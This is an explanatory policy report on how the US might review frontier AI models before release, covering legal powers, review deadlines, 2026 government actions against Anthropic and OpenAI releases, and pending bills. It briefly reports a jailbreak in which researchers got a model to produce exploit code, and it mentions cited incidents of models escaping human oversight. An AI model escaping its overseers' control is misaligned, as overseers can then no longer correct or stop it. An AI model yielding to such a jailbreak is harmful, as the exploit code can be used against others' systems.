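# Review timelines and independence in pre-deployment approval of frontier AI

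## What does it mean to approve an AI model before release?

Under pre-deployment approval, a company may not release an AI model until a public body has approved it. Governments already require such approval for new drugs, airliners and nuclear reactors. Legislators, companies and researchers disagree about whether to require it for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available when they are built. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the companies that develop them.

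In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Daniel Carpenter (2024) defined approval regulation as having two parts. A product must undergo a minimum of experiments, and the government must grant or withhold a licence based at least partly on the results. Carpenter doubted that this model, "simplistically applied", would suit frontier AI. Many proposals described as approval lack the second part. They would require developers to test their models, or to let others test them, without making release depend on the results.

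### From training to release

A developer trains a model over weeks or months by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. During training, the developer saves copies of the model called checkpoints. The developer then trains a promising checkpoint further so that it follows instructions and refuses certain requests, which produces more checkpoints. Outside testers may therefore examine a different version from the one customers eventually get.

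Employees often use a model before any customer does. This internal deployment can include writing the company's software, running experiments and helping to build the next model. Many developers then give limited access to a chosen group, such as security firms or large customers. General release comes last, in one of two forms. A hosted model's weights stay on computers the developer controls, and users reach the model through a website or programming interface, so the developer can alter it or switch it off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies.

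A government could place a review before any of these steps, and existing proposals differ on which. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for voluntary government access up to 30 days before a developer shares a model with "other trusted partners", which puts the review ahead of limited access. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares bills including the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, and the draft SAFE AI Act, which would have government evaluators test models before internal deployment as well. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations asked Senate leaders for examination before both internal deployment and release, citing incidents in which models had escaped human oversight.

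An early review covers more of the risk but examines a less finished model. If the review takes place just before general release, the model is close to the final product, but employees may have used it for months and the company has a launch date to protect. Keeping reviewers on site throughout is one way to avoid having to choose between the two. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed legislation that would include "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access much like an employee's. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators voluntarily.

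### Five legal powers

"Licensing", "vetting" and "approval" serve in this debate as loose names for at least five different powers.

A duty to notify requires the developer to tell a public body that a model exists or will be released, while a duty to publish a safety report requires it to tell the public what the model can do and what risks the developer found. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, included a duty to publish such a report. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the report would be due before or at deployment, and developers could redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages.

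An access window is a period before release in which a reviewer can test the model. The window alone includes no power to stop the release, but a law can add one. An official can use that power to issue a stop order, which blocks or withdraws a model that the developer could otherwise release. An approval requirement makes release unlawful until a public body consents.

Suppose a company called Alder plans to release a hosted model, Heron, on Monday 8 March 2027, and a government reviewer suspects that Heron could help someone attack power grids. For each of the five powers, the table shows Alder's position on that day if the law contains only that power.

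| Power | What Alder must do first | Reviewer is still testing | Reviewer has confirmed the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to notify | Tell the agency about Heron | May release | May release |
| Duty to publish | Post the safety report | May release | May release |
| Access window | Give the reviewer the full period of access | May release once the period ends | May release once the period ends |
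| Stop order | Nothing | May release | May not release if an official has issued the order |
| Approval requirement | Apply and receive a yes | May not release | May not release |

Alder might hold Heron back in the upper rows too, for fear of lawsuits or bad publicity, but the choice would be Alder's. If the access window is voluntary, Alder could also refuse the reviewer access and release Heron on the same day.

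The two bottom rows differ most when the reviewer is slow. If the reviewer has not acted, Alder can release Heron under a stop-order system but not under an approval requirement. A developer with something to hide therefore benefits from delays in a stop-order system. Under an approval requirement, Alder has a strong reason to hand over its evidence promptly and an equally strong reason to press the reviewer to hurry.

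OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed very different designs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's plan, under which the evaluator could not block deployment, with one that Anthropic published eight days later, under which the government could block or reverse it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likened the Anthropic plan to the work of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies an aircraft design before airlines may fly it. The elements he listed are somewhat different: compulsory testing by a qualified third party, followed by a government power to "block or deter" deployment if the risks prove unacceptable. This is closer to an access window backed by a stop order. It would differ from approval if a developer could release a model before the government had decided, and Amodei's list does not specify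 whether it could.

### The review clock

Any power to make a developer wait before releasing a model needs a time limit, with rules for when the review period starts, how long it lasts, what pauses it, and what happens if it expires without a decision.

The stated length of a review can mislead, because the deadline also depends on when the review period starts and whether it pauses. Suppose Alder files its papers on 4 January 2027 under a law that allows 60 days for review. If the period starts on filing and never pauses, the reviewer must decide by 5 March, three days before the planned release. If it instead starts when the reviewer accepts the file as complete, on 18 January, and pauses for 15 days while Alder answers a question, the deadline moves to 3 April, almost four weeks after the planned release. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, calls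 this formal acceptance of an application "docketing".

A review may have a statutory deadline, which the law sets and the reviewer must meet, or a goal date, which is a target. Missing a goal date has no legal effect on the application.

The fourth setting, the default rule, determines what happens to the application if the deadline passes without a decision. The law might treat Heron as approved, treat it as refused, or leave the application pending and the release unlawful. If Heron is approved by default, the approval requirement works much like a stop order with a compulsory waiting period before release, because the reviewer must act by the deadline or lose the chance to act before release. If the application stays pending, a statutory deadline may give Alder little more than a target date would, unless a court can order the reviewer to decide.

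### Two directions of independence

A reviewer can be too close to the company whose model it tests, or too close to the president and the departments the president directs. These problems have different remedies, and a design that secures one kind of independence can fail to secure the other.

An auditor can depend on the developer for money, access and the choice of tests. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised the White House that they will each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. These auditors are outside the government, but the companies they audit hire them. The pledge also sets no deadline for completing the audits.

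The executive can influence a testing body through its budget, instructions and the power to dismiss its officials. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, belongs to no developer, but it is part of the Commerce Department and so answers to a member of the president's cabinet. Because its testing is voluntary, it also depends on developers agreeing to give it access to their models. For-cause removal protection has partly shielded some US agencies from presidential pressure by letting the president dismiss officials only for stated reasons such as neglect or misconduct.

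Under both the July version of the FRONTIER Act and Amodei's scheme, the executive branch would decide who may review AI models, even where a private body does the testing. The Act would have a Commerce Department official license the private organisations that verify developers' work. Amodei would accept either a government agency or private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects.

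### The case for and against approval

The main argument for approval is that some harm is irreversible once a model is released. Anthropic's Mythos, a model with advanced abilities to find and exploit software flaws, provided a concrete example in 2026. An article on the website of Encode, an advocacy group, argues that if models like Mythos are as powerful as the companies claim, waiting for harm could end in a catastrophe that is hard to mitigate. Amodei makes a similar argument by comparing AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy and can kill large numbers of people when badly designed.

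The argument is strongest for open-weight models, because no later order can retrieve the copies. A developer can switch off a hosted model, but by then an attacker may already have broken into a hospital network or copied a weapon design. In either case the argument supports some check before release, but it supports approval over a stop order only to the extent that reviewers are likely to be late. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, suggested in the Encode article that advisory access might be preferable to a veto. Toner's example was the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, which could have used early access to Mythos to organise the defence of critical infrastructure.

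Opponents of pre-release approval object first to delay. The Center for Data Innovation, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026), warned that even an arrangement short of formal licensing would leave companies unsure how far the government's influence over releases extends. Delay hurts developers because a model may stay at the frontier for only a few months before a rival overtakes it. The strength of the objection depends on how the review timeline is set and whether the reviewer would find anything the developer had missed.

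A second objection concerns competition. Daniel Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argued that mandatory vetting would probably add little security while doing significant harm to innovation and competition. The usual mechanism is that established companies can pay for lawyers, test reports and months of delay more easily than newcomers can, so a rule meant to restrain the largest developers may end up protecting them. A high capability threshold, the level of measured ability at which strict rules begin, would spare most small firms but not one that was about to catch up with the leaders.

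Approval can also give the government political leverage over developers. Turner Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, pointed out that when developers need approval to earn revenue from a model, the government can demand concessions in return. An administration might begin by asking for safeguards against cyberweapons and later ask a company to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel would keep to voluntary testing at CAISI. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects an approval body to punish companies out of political favour, and considers the danger especially high for a product that can produce speech. Amodei, who wants a power to block releases, accepts part of this concern. He asks for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" and would limit the power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons,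 loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three.

Better review timelines could resolve two of the three objections, but not the one about leverage. That objection also applies to stop orders, since an official who can halt a release can bargain over it.

### What US federal law contains

As of early December 2026, no federal statute creates any of the five powers specifically for frontier models.

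A 2023 executive order required frontier developers to share safety test results, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Some state laws impose duties to publish, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers the statutes on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting in California, New York and Illinois. The federal access window is voluntary. Executive Order 14409 invites developers to take part, and one of its clauses rules out reading that invitation as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), saw possible gaps in coverage if major developers decline or if the review is too short to find the risks. The White House accord of September, which includes the promise to hire auditors, is also voluntary, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally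 binding' safety commitments*, called the result a self-regulatory framework.

Older laws complicate the question of what counts as approval. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department used a general trade power as a stop order when it imposed export controls on Fable, another Anthropic model. The Institute for Law & AI called the outcome a "de facto licensing regime" and concluded that Congress urgently needs to write a proper statute. The Cato Institute cites the same intervention to argue against an approval system. Hashim and colleagues made a stronger claim about current practice, arguing that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

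Congress has not yet settled this question. House committees cleared eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared in December were all still proposals, and each would give the government power to block dangerous models.

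## What happened when the White House reviewed model releases in 2026?

The executive branch was already intervening in model releases while bills moved through committee. Between June and September 2026, it forced two Anthropic models offline, asked OpenAI to hold back a third model, finished but did not publish a review framework, and signed a voluntary accord with six companies.

### From Mythos to the June order

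In April, Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities. White House officials soon briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for a response. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first without being able to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

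An executive order was supposed to follow, but the White House postponed it in May. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that officials' fights over how restrictive and how mandatory the programme should be delayed it by several weeks. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website, described an original draft with a compulsory 90-day review. It also said that developers had reportedly asked for 14 days, and that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had reportedly lobbied the president before he pulled the draft. The dispute over whether the programme should be mandatory is well attested, but the 90-day figure is best treated as unconfirmed.

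President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

### Section 3 of the order, clause by clause

Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to create a benchmark and a voluntary framework. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

Clause (a) calls for a classified benchmarking process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Read strictly, the phrase refers to the threshold, but whoever sets a secret threshold largely decides which models cross it. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not know the threshold until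 the government discloses it. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order.

Under the framework, clause (b) allows a developer to ask whether a model is covered, give the government access, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early. The government's access can last up to 30 days and comes before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners". Most press accounts, including Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, instead count the 30 days back from public release.

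The difference can amount to weeks. Suppose Alder plans to give Heron to a few security firms on 8 February 2027 and to the public on 8 March. Under the order's wording, the government could get access on 9 January at the earliest, before the security firms do. Under the press version, its access could start on 6 February and run until the public launch. The order therefore gives reviewers an earlier and less finished model, and provides no review period for the month between limited and general release. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would comply. The order doesn't require anyone to reach a decision when the period ends.

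Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models, but section 5 preserves whatever authority departments already have by law. The order therefore does not bar such requirements altogether, although a White House official later cited it as doing so, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July. Section 5 also rules out any right enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue to enforce clause (c). Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of its existing powers.

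### Fable and Mythos go offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos went with fewer safeguards to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government testing body), private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards.

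At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

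Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. His stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Just Security noted that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

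Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how an attacker could exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Spencer Fane's lawyers noted that more than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated in an open letter.

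Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

In return, Anthropic committed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. It also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised designated agencies early access to any future model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards.

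Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, the jailbreak alone seems a weak reason to withdraw the model. The government may have had other evidence. Semafor reported a suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique, but Fortune (2026), which relayed the report, noted that the basis for the suspicion was unclear.

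Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. According to Spencer Fane, the 30 June letter sets no criteria for doing so and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. The only legal challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which uses Fable and has employees in Canada. It sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside.

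### GPT-5.6 waits thirteen days

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked but did not order the company to limit initial access to government-approved partners. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. The source said Lutnick also wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" the model.

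OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June to about 20 companies, a figure from Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that day that the company had been planning an open launch. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI accepted the restriction as a short-term step but objected to making it the "long-term default".

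CAISI then ran further tests, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. Axios reported this on 8 July, and GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July.

OpenAI had even less to contest than Anthropic did. The administration had not published a standard for the model to meet. It had also not issued an order, so OpenAI had no decision to appeal.

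| Model and users | Government action | Access lost or delayed | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, all users | Licence requirement after public release | 12 June to 1 July | 19 days |
| Mythos 5, listed organisations | Licence requirement after partner release | 12 June to 26 June | 14 days until cleared |
| GPT-5.6, general public | Request before public release | 26 June to 9 July | 13 days |

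Some sources put the Fable interruption at 18 days because they count to the lifting of the controls, a day before users regained access. All three periods are shorter than 30 days, but none falls within the access window that the order describes. OpenAI's trusted partners already had GPT-5.6 during its 13-day wait, and the public had been using Fable for three days when the letter arrived. The framework also did not exist yet, and the 60 days for writing it ran until 1 August.

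### An unpublished framework and a voluntary accord

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House declined to release the text, although the order classifies only the benchmarking process. Companies saw the final version at a meeting the next day.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed on that meeting, who spoke to Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August. The framework covers closed models, not open-weight ones, that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During a 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with limits on employee access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from across the administration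 would take part, with no single office in charge.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, which would let reviewers test something nearer to the final product. But the order's wording puts government access ahead of access for outside partners, so a company that shares a model with partners well before launch would find it hard to follow both the order and this advice.

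Administration officials told companies that they were considering an extension to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that the companies in the room had helped shape the text by sending back edits on a draft, but that officials did not let them photograph or scan the final version. Developers outside the room had less information. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, set out what remained unknown about it in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), including whether developers could still share models with foreign governments.

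On 29 September Trump signed a separate accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to maintain internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess them, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. These steps govern how companies supervise themselves and give government reviewers no time with a model before release. The signatories left open the possibility of making the steps law later.

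### A licensing system or a limited response?

In the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that the administration has created a licensing system without a statute. He grants that no single step amounts to licensing, but thinks that together the steps let the president set the standard a model must meet, choose who gets it early and decide when the public may have it. The export controls matter to this argument mainly as a threat. Two weeks after Anthropic lost its newest models, OpenAI agreed to a restriction it disliked, and Conner considers it certain that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic.

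Dean Ball reached a similar conclusion from a more market-friendly position. When Trump signed the order, Ball predicted that the voluntary testing programme would work as involuntary preapproval. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, he judged his prediction correct. He added that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration.

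The administration says it used existing powers to address a specific danger. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that the decision behind the Anthropic letter rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon. He said CAISI did the assessment work. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler also explained that an is-informed letter does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications. The White House official who spoke to Axios denied that OpenAI had received any clearance for GPT-5.6: "No such permission is required or granted."

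Parts of this defence are well supported. Commerce withdrew the controls after 18 days, once Anthropic had changed its safeguards. The law firm Mayer Brown found a factual basis in the public record for the worry about foreign military intelligence (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Conner himself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

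The legal basis is shakier. Export rules control the "release" of technology to foreigners, and it is unclear whether using a hosted model counts as one. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce treated remote access to cloud software as outside those rules, and a bill now before Congress would give it authority over remote access. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, notes that a Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights or source code. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own models on its answers. The essay finds this reply weak because the rules on releases to foreigners within the United States exclude software in machine-readable form, even though engineers can reverse-engineer it with effort. The military-intelligence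 rule Lutnick cited also applies to particular countries, whereas his letter covered foreign nationals everywhere, a combination Mayer Brown called unprecedented.

Officials have also undercut the claim that participation is voluntary. 9to5Mac paraphrased an X post by Lutnick as saying that his staff had worked with Anthropic to "evaluate and approve" its models. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler answered that any company that ignored the order's pathway now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of its models.

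Legally, the Anthropic letter worked as a stop order on models already in use. The request to OpenAI had no legal force, but OpenAI waited for an answer, which delayed the launch much as an approval requirement would have. Whether developers now face a licensing system depends on what would happen to one that declined such a request and released its model anyway, which OpenAI did not test.

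## What review periods and powers do the US bills propose?

A statute could settle who reviews a model, for how long, and with what power to stop it, all of which the White House left open in 2026. Members of Congress, Anthropic and its chief executive have drafted or outlined about ten proposals since September 2025. Among the published bill texts, those that restrict a developer before release set no date by which the reviewer must finish, and the only one with firm dates for the government lets the developer release first.

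### A bar on release with no pass mark

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025) would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system without taking part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The bill, by Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It counts any access outside the developer's custody as deployment, so the ban applies to limited previews and open-weight releases but not to use by the company's own staff.

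The bill requires developers to participate in testing, although its wording resembles an approval requirement. The Energy Department would run classified tests, including attempts to break a model's safeguards as skilled attackers would, and give the developer a formal report on the risks. The bill sets no passing score or duration for the tests and gives no power to refuse a model because of the results, so in Carpenter's terms it requires experiments but no licence.

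Much would depend on the word "participate", which the bill does not define. If Alder hands over Heron's weights, code and training data at the department's request, and the testers are still working on 8 March, Alder could argue that it is participating and may release. The department could reply that participation lasts until the tests end. Under the department's reading, a slow tester could delay Heron indefinitely, and the bill would work much like an approval requirement. A developer that releases in the mistaken belief that it may do so faces a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum.

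The start date is also a problem. The bar has no delayed effective date, but the department would have 90 days to create the programme. Read literally, the bill would prevent developers from lawfully deploying a covered system during those 90 days, because none could comply.

The sponsors also want the tests to inform later legislation. The Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, with recommendations on licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported on 15 September that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

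### Twenty-one days for the NSA

The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a bill by Democratic senator Mark Warner (2026), would require a provider to give the NSA a frontier model, its weights and the software needed to run it at least 21 calendar days before the provider "introduces" the model "into interstate or foreign commerce". The June executive order, by contrast, set a 30-day maximum for a voluntary arrangement.

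The phrase about commerce may make the deadline earlier. If Alder sells early access to a few security firms on 8 February, a month before the public launch, the 21 days probably count back from the sale, so Alder would have to give the NSA access by 18 January.

Warner would have the NSA open a secure test-bed where operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure could see how a new model affects their systems before its public release. This resembles Toner's suggestion that early access should help defenders prepare. Other federal agencies and outside researchers could use the test-bed too, so several groups may have to do their testing in the same three weeks.

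S. 5061 does not let the NSA stop a release. The law firm King & Spalding reads the bill the same way in *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, saying that it requires access but neither approval nor fixes. The tests could still lead the government to stop a release under an older law. If the NSA found on day 20 that Heron could disable a power grid, the Commerce Department could use that evidence to send Alder the kind of export letter it sent Anthropic in June. The new letter would raise the same legal doubts as the June one.

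The bill defines a frontier model by its ability to perform, or to be modified to perform, tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. A new AI Risk Board in the Commerce Department would develop the process for deciding which capabilities qualify. The bill requires the board to be set up within 90 days of enactment and to meet within 120, but sets no deadline for developing that process. Because the access duty has no delayed start, providers would at first have to judge for themselves whether it applied.

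### A fine that depends on the NSA's speed

The fine in Warner's bill depends on when the NSA shares its security guidance, which the developer does not control. A provider that breaches the access duty pays at least $100,000 for each day its model is available "without having obtained the voluntary security guidance" from the NSA. Developers do not have to follow the guidance. The NSA "shall share" relevant guidance based on its tests, but the bill sets no deadline for doing so.

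If Alder gives the NSA access on 15 February, 21 days before launch, it has met its duty and owes no fine, even if the guidance never arrives. If it gives access on 26 February, eleven days late, and still launches on 8 March, the fine runs from the launch until the guidance comes. The minimum fine would be $1.4 million if the guidance came on 22 March and $6 million if it came on 7 May. Alder's breach is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how long the NSA takes.

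A deadline for the guidance would fix this, as would a fine based on the number of days of access the developer withheld.

The bill also lets providers correct a breach. Before starting an enforcement action, the Attorney General must notify the provider and give it seven calendar days to withdraw the model and grant the NSA access. For hosted models, this weakens the deterrent against launching early. Alder could release Heron without telling the NSA, keep selling it until a week after the notice, then withdraw it and probably owe nothing. The developer of an open-weight model could take down only its own download page, and the bill does not specify whether that would count as withdrawal.

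### A longer window and a stalled compromise

Warner has also sponsored the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with fellow Democrats Brian Schatz and Andy Kim. It provides for a longer access period of 45 days, so Alder would have to hand over Heron by 22 January for a launch on 8 March. A Republican objection blocked the bill on the Senate floor on 29 September. An objection stops the Senate from passing a bill by unanimous agreement but does not defeat it. Warner promised to keep pushing the bill, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks it*.

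A bipartisan group of senators was meanwhile discussing a stronger power, which would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters account of the draft by John Thune, the Senate majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Companies could challenge a decision to block a model in federal court. The draft would also create a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and it would override state AI laws.

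The negotiators had not agreed how much power the government should have or who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted any deal to make developers work with government experts on testing. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether the power to block would come with a review period. Without one, officials would have to learn of a dangerous model from the developer or the press.

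*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. But on 29 September, the day of the Republican objection and Trump's voluntary accord, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could introduce one before the November election.

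### The House adds a stop order

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would require developers to publish a report on each new frontier model before or at release. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would also need audits by licensed private organisations every six months. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the discussion draft with four colleagues on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

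The draft's rules for frontier models included no access window and no stop order. The draft would have written CAISI into law and authorised $100 million a year for it. It would also have barred any government from using information that a developer shared with CAISI to regulate that developer's activity. That restriction would encourage companies to be open with their testers, but it would also make it hard for officials to act on what the testers learned.

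Eight days after the draft came out, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its export letter. In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, a separate bill based on one part of the draft, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill kept the requirement for a report by release and gave the government a power to stop models, with limits on its use. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the bill was a response to the letter.

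The *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (Obernolte, 2026) requires no wait before release. The July text, which Trahan proposed to revise in November, puts its heaviest duties on "very large" developers, which have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each must hire a licensed private verifier that reports at least every six months on whether the expected benefits of the developer's models outweigh their catastrophic risks. If the verifier finds a weakness, it recommends corrections, and the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do.

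The verifier's opinion would not decide whether a model may be released. The bill's section on verification would penalize a developer for withholding access or reports, but it lists no penalty for failing to make a recommended correction. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier after the department licensed the first available one.

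### What counts as an imminent catastrophic risk?

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only certain kinds of contribution, such as helping to build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the developer's control.

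The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. This test is less demanding than the word "imminent" suggests, because the disaster itself may be some way off. A secretary could rely on the definition to stop a model before anyone had misused it, though a developer would probably argue in court for the ordinary meaning of the word.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the government would receive a lot of information but could act only on large events. Developers would have to report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours, and three of the four kinds, including the theft of a model's weights, require no harm. The broad definition of imminence partly answers this objection, but a secretary still could not act on a theft without linking it to possible harm on the scale the bill requires.

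The definition would also have mattered in the Fable dispute. Help with a cyberweapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", and Anthropic found that other models could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic reported its test in a company statement in June, but under the FRONTIER Act the test would have been evidence in a hearing.

### How a FRONTIER Act order would run

The secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip both by explaining in writing why the risk is too urgent to wait. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To keep the model offline for longer, the secretary must make a written finding and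 issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed on new findings.

Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on Alder on 8 March 2027, the day of the launch:

- **18 March:** Alder requests a hearing, on the last day allowed.
- **17 April:** The secretary rules against Alder, on the last day allowed, and issues a final order.
- **16 July:** The final order lapses unless the secretary has renewed it.

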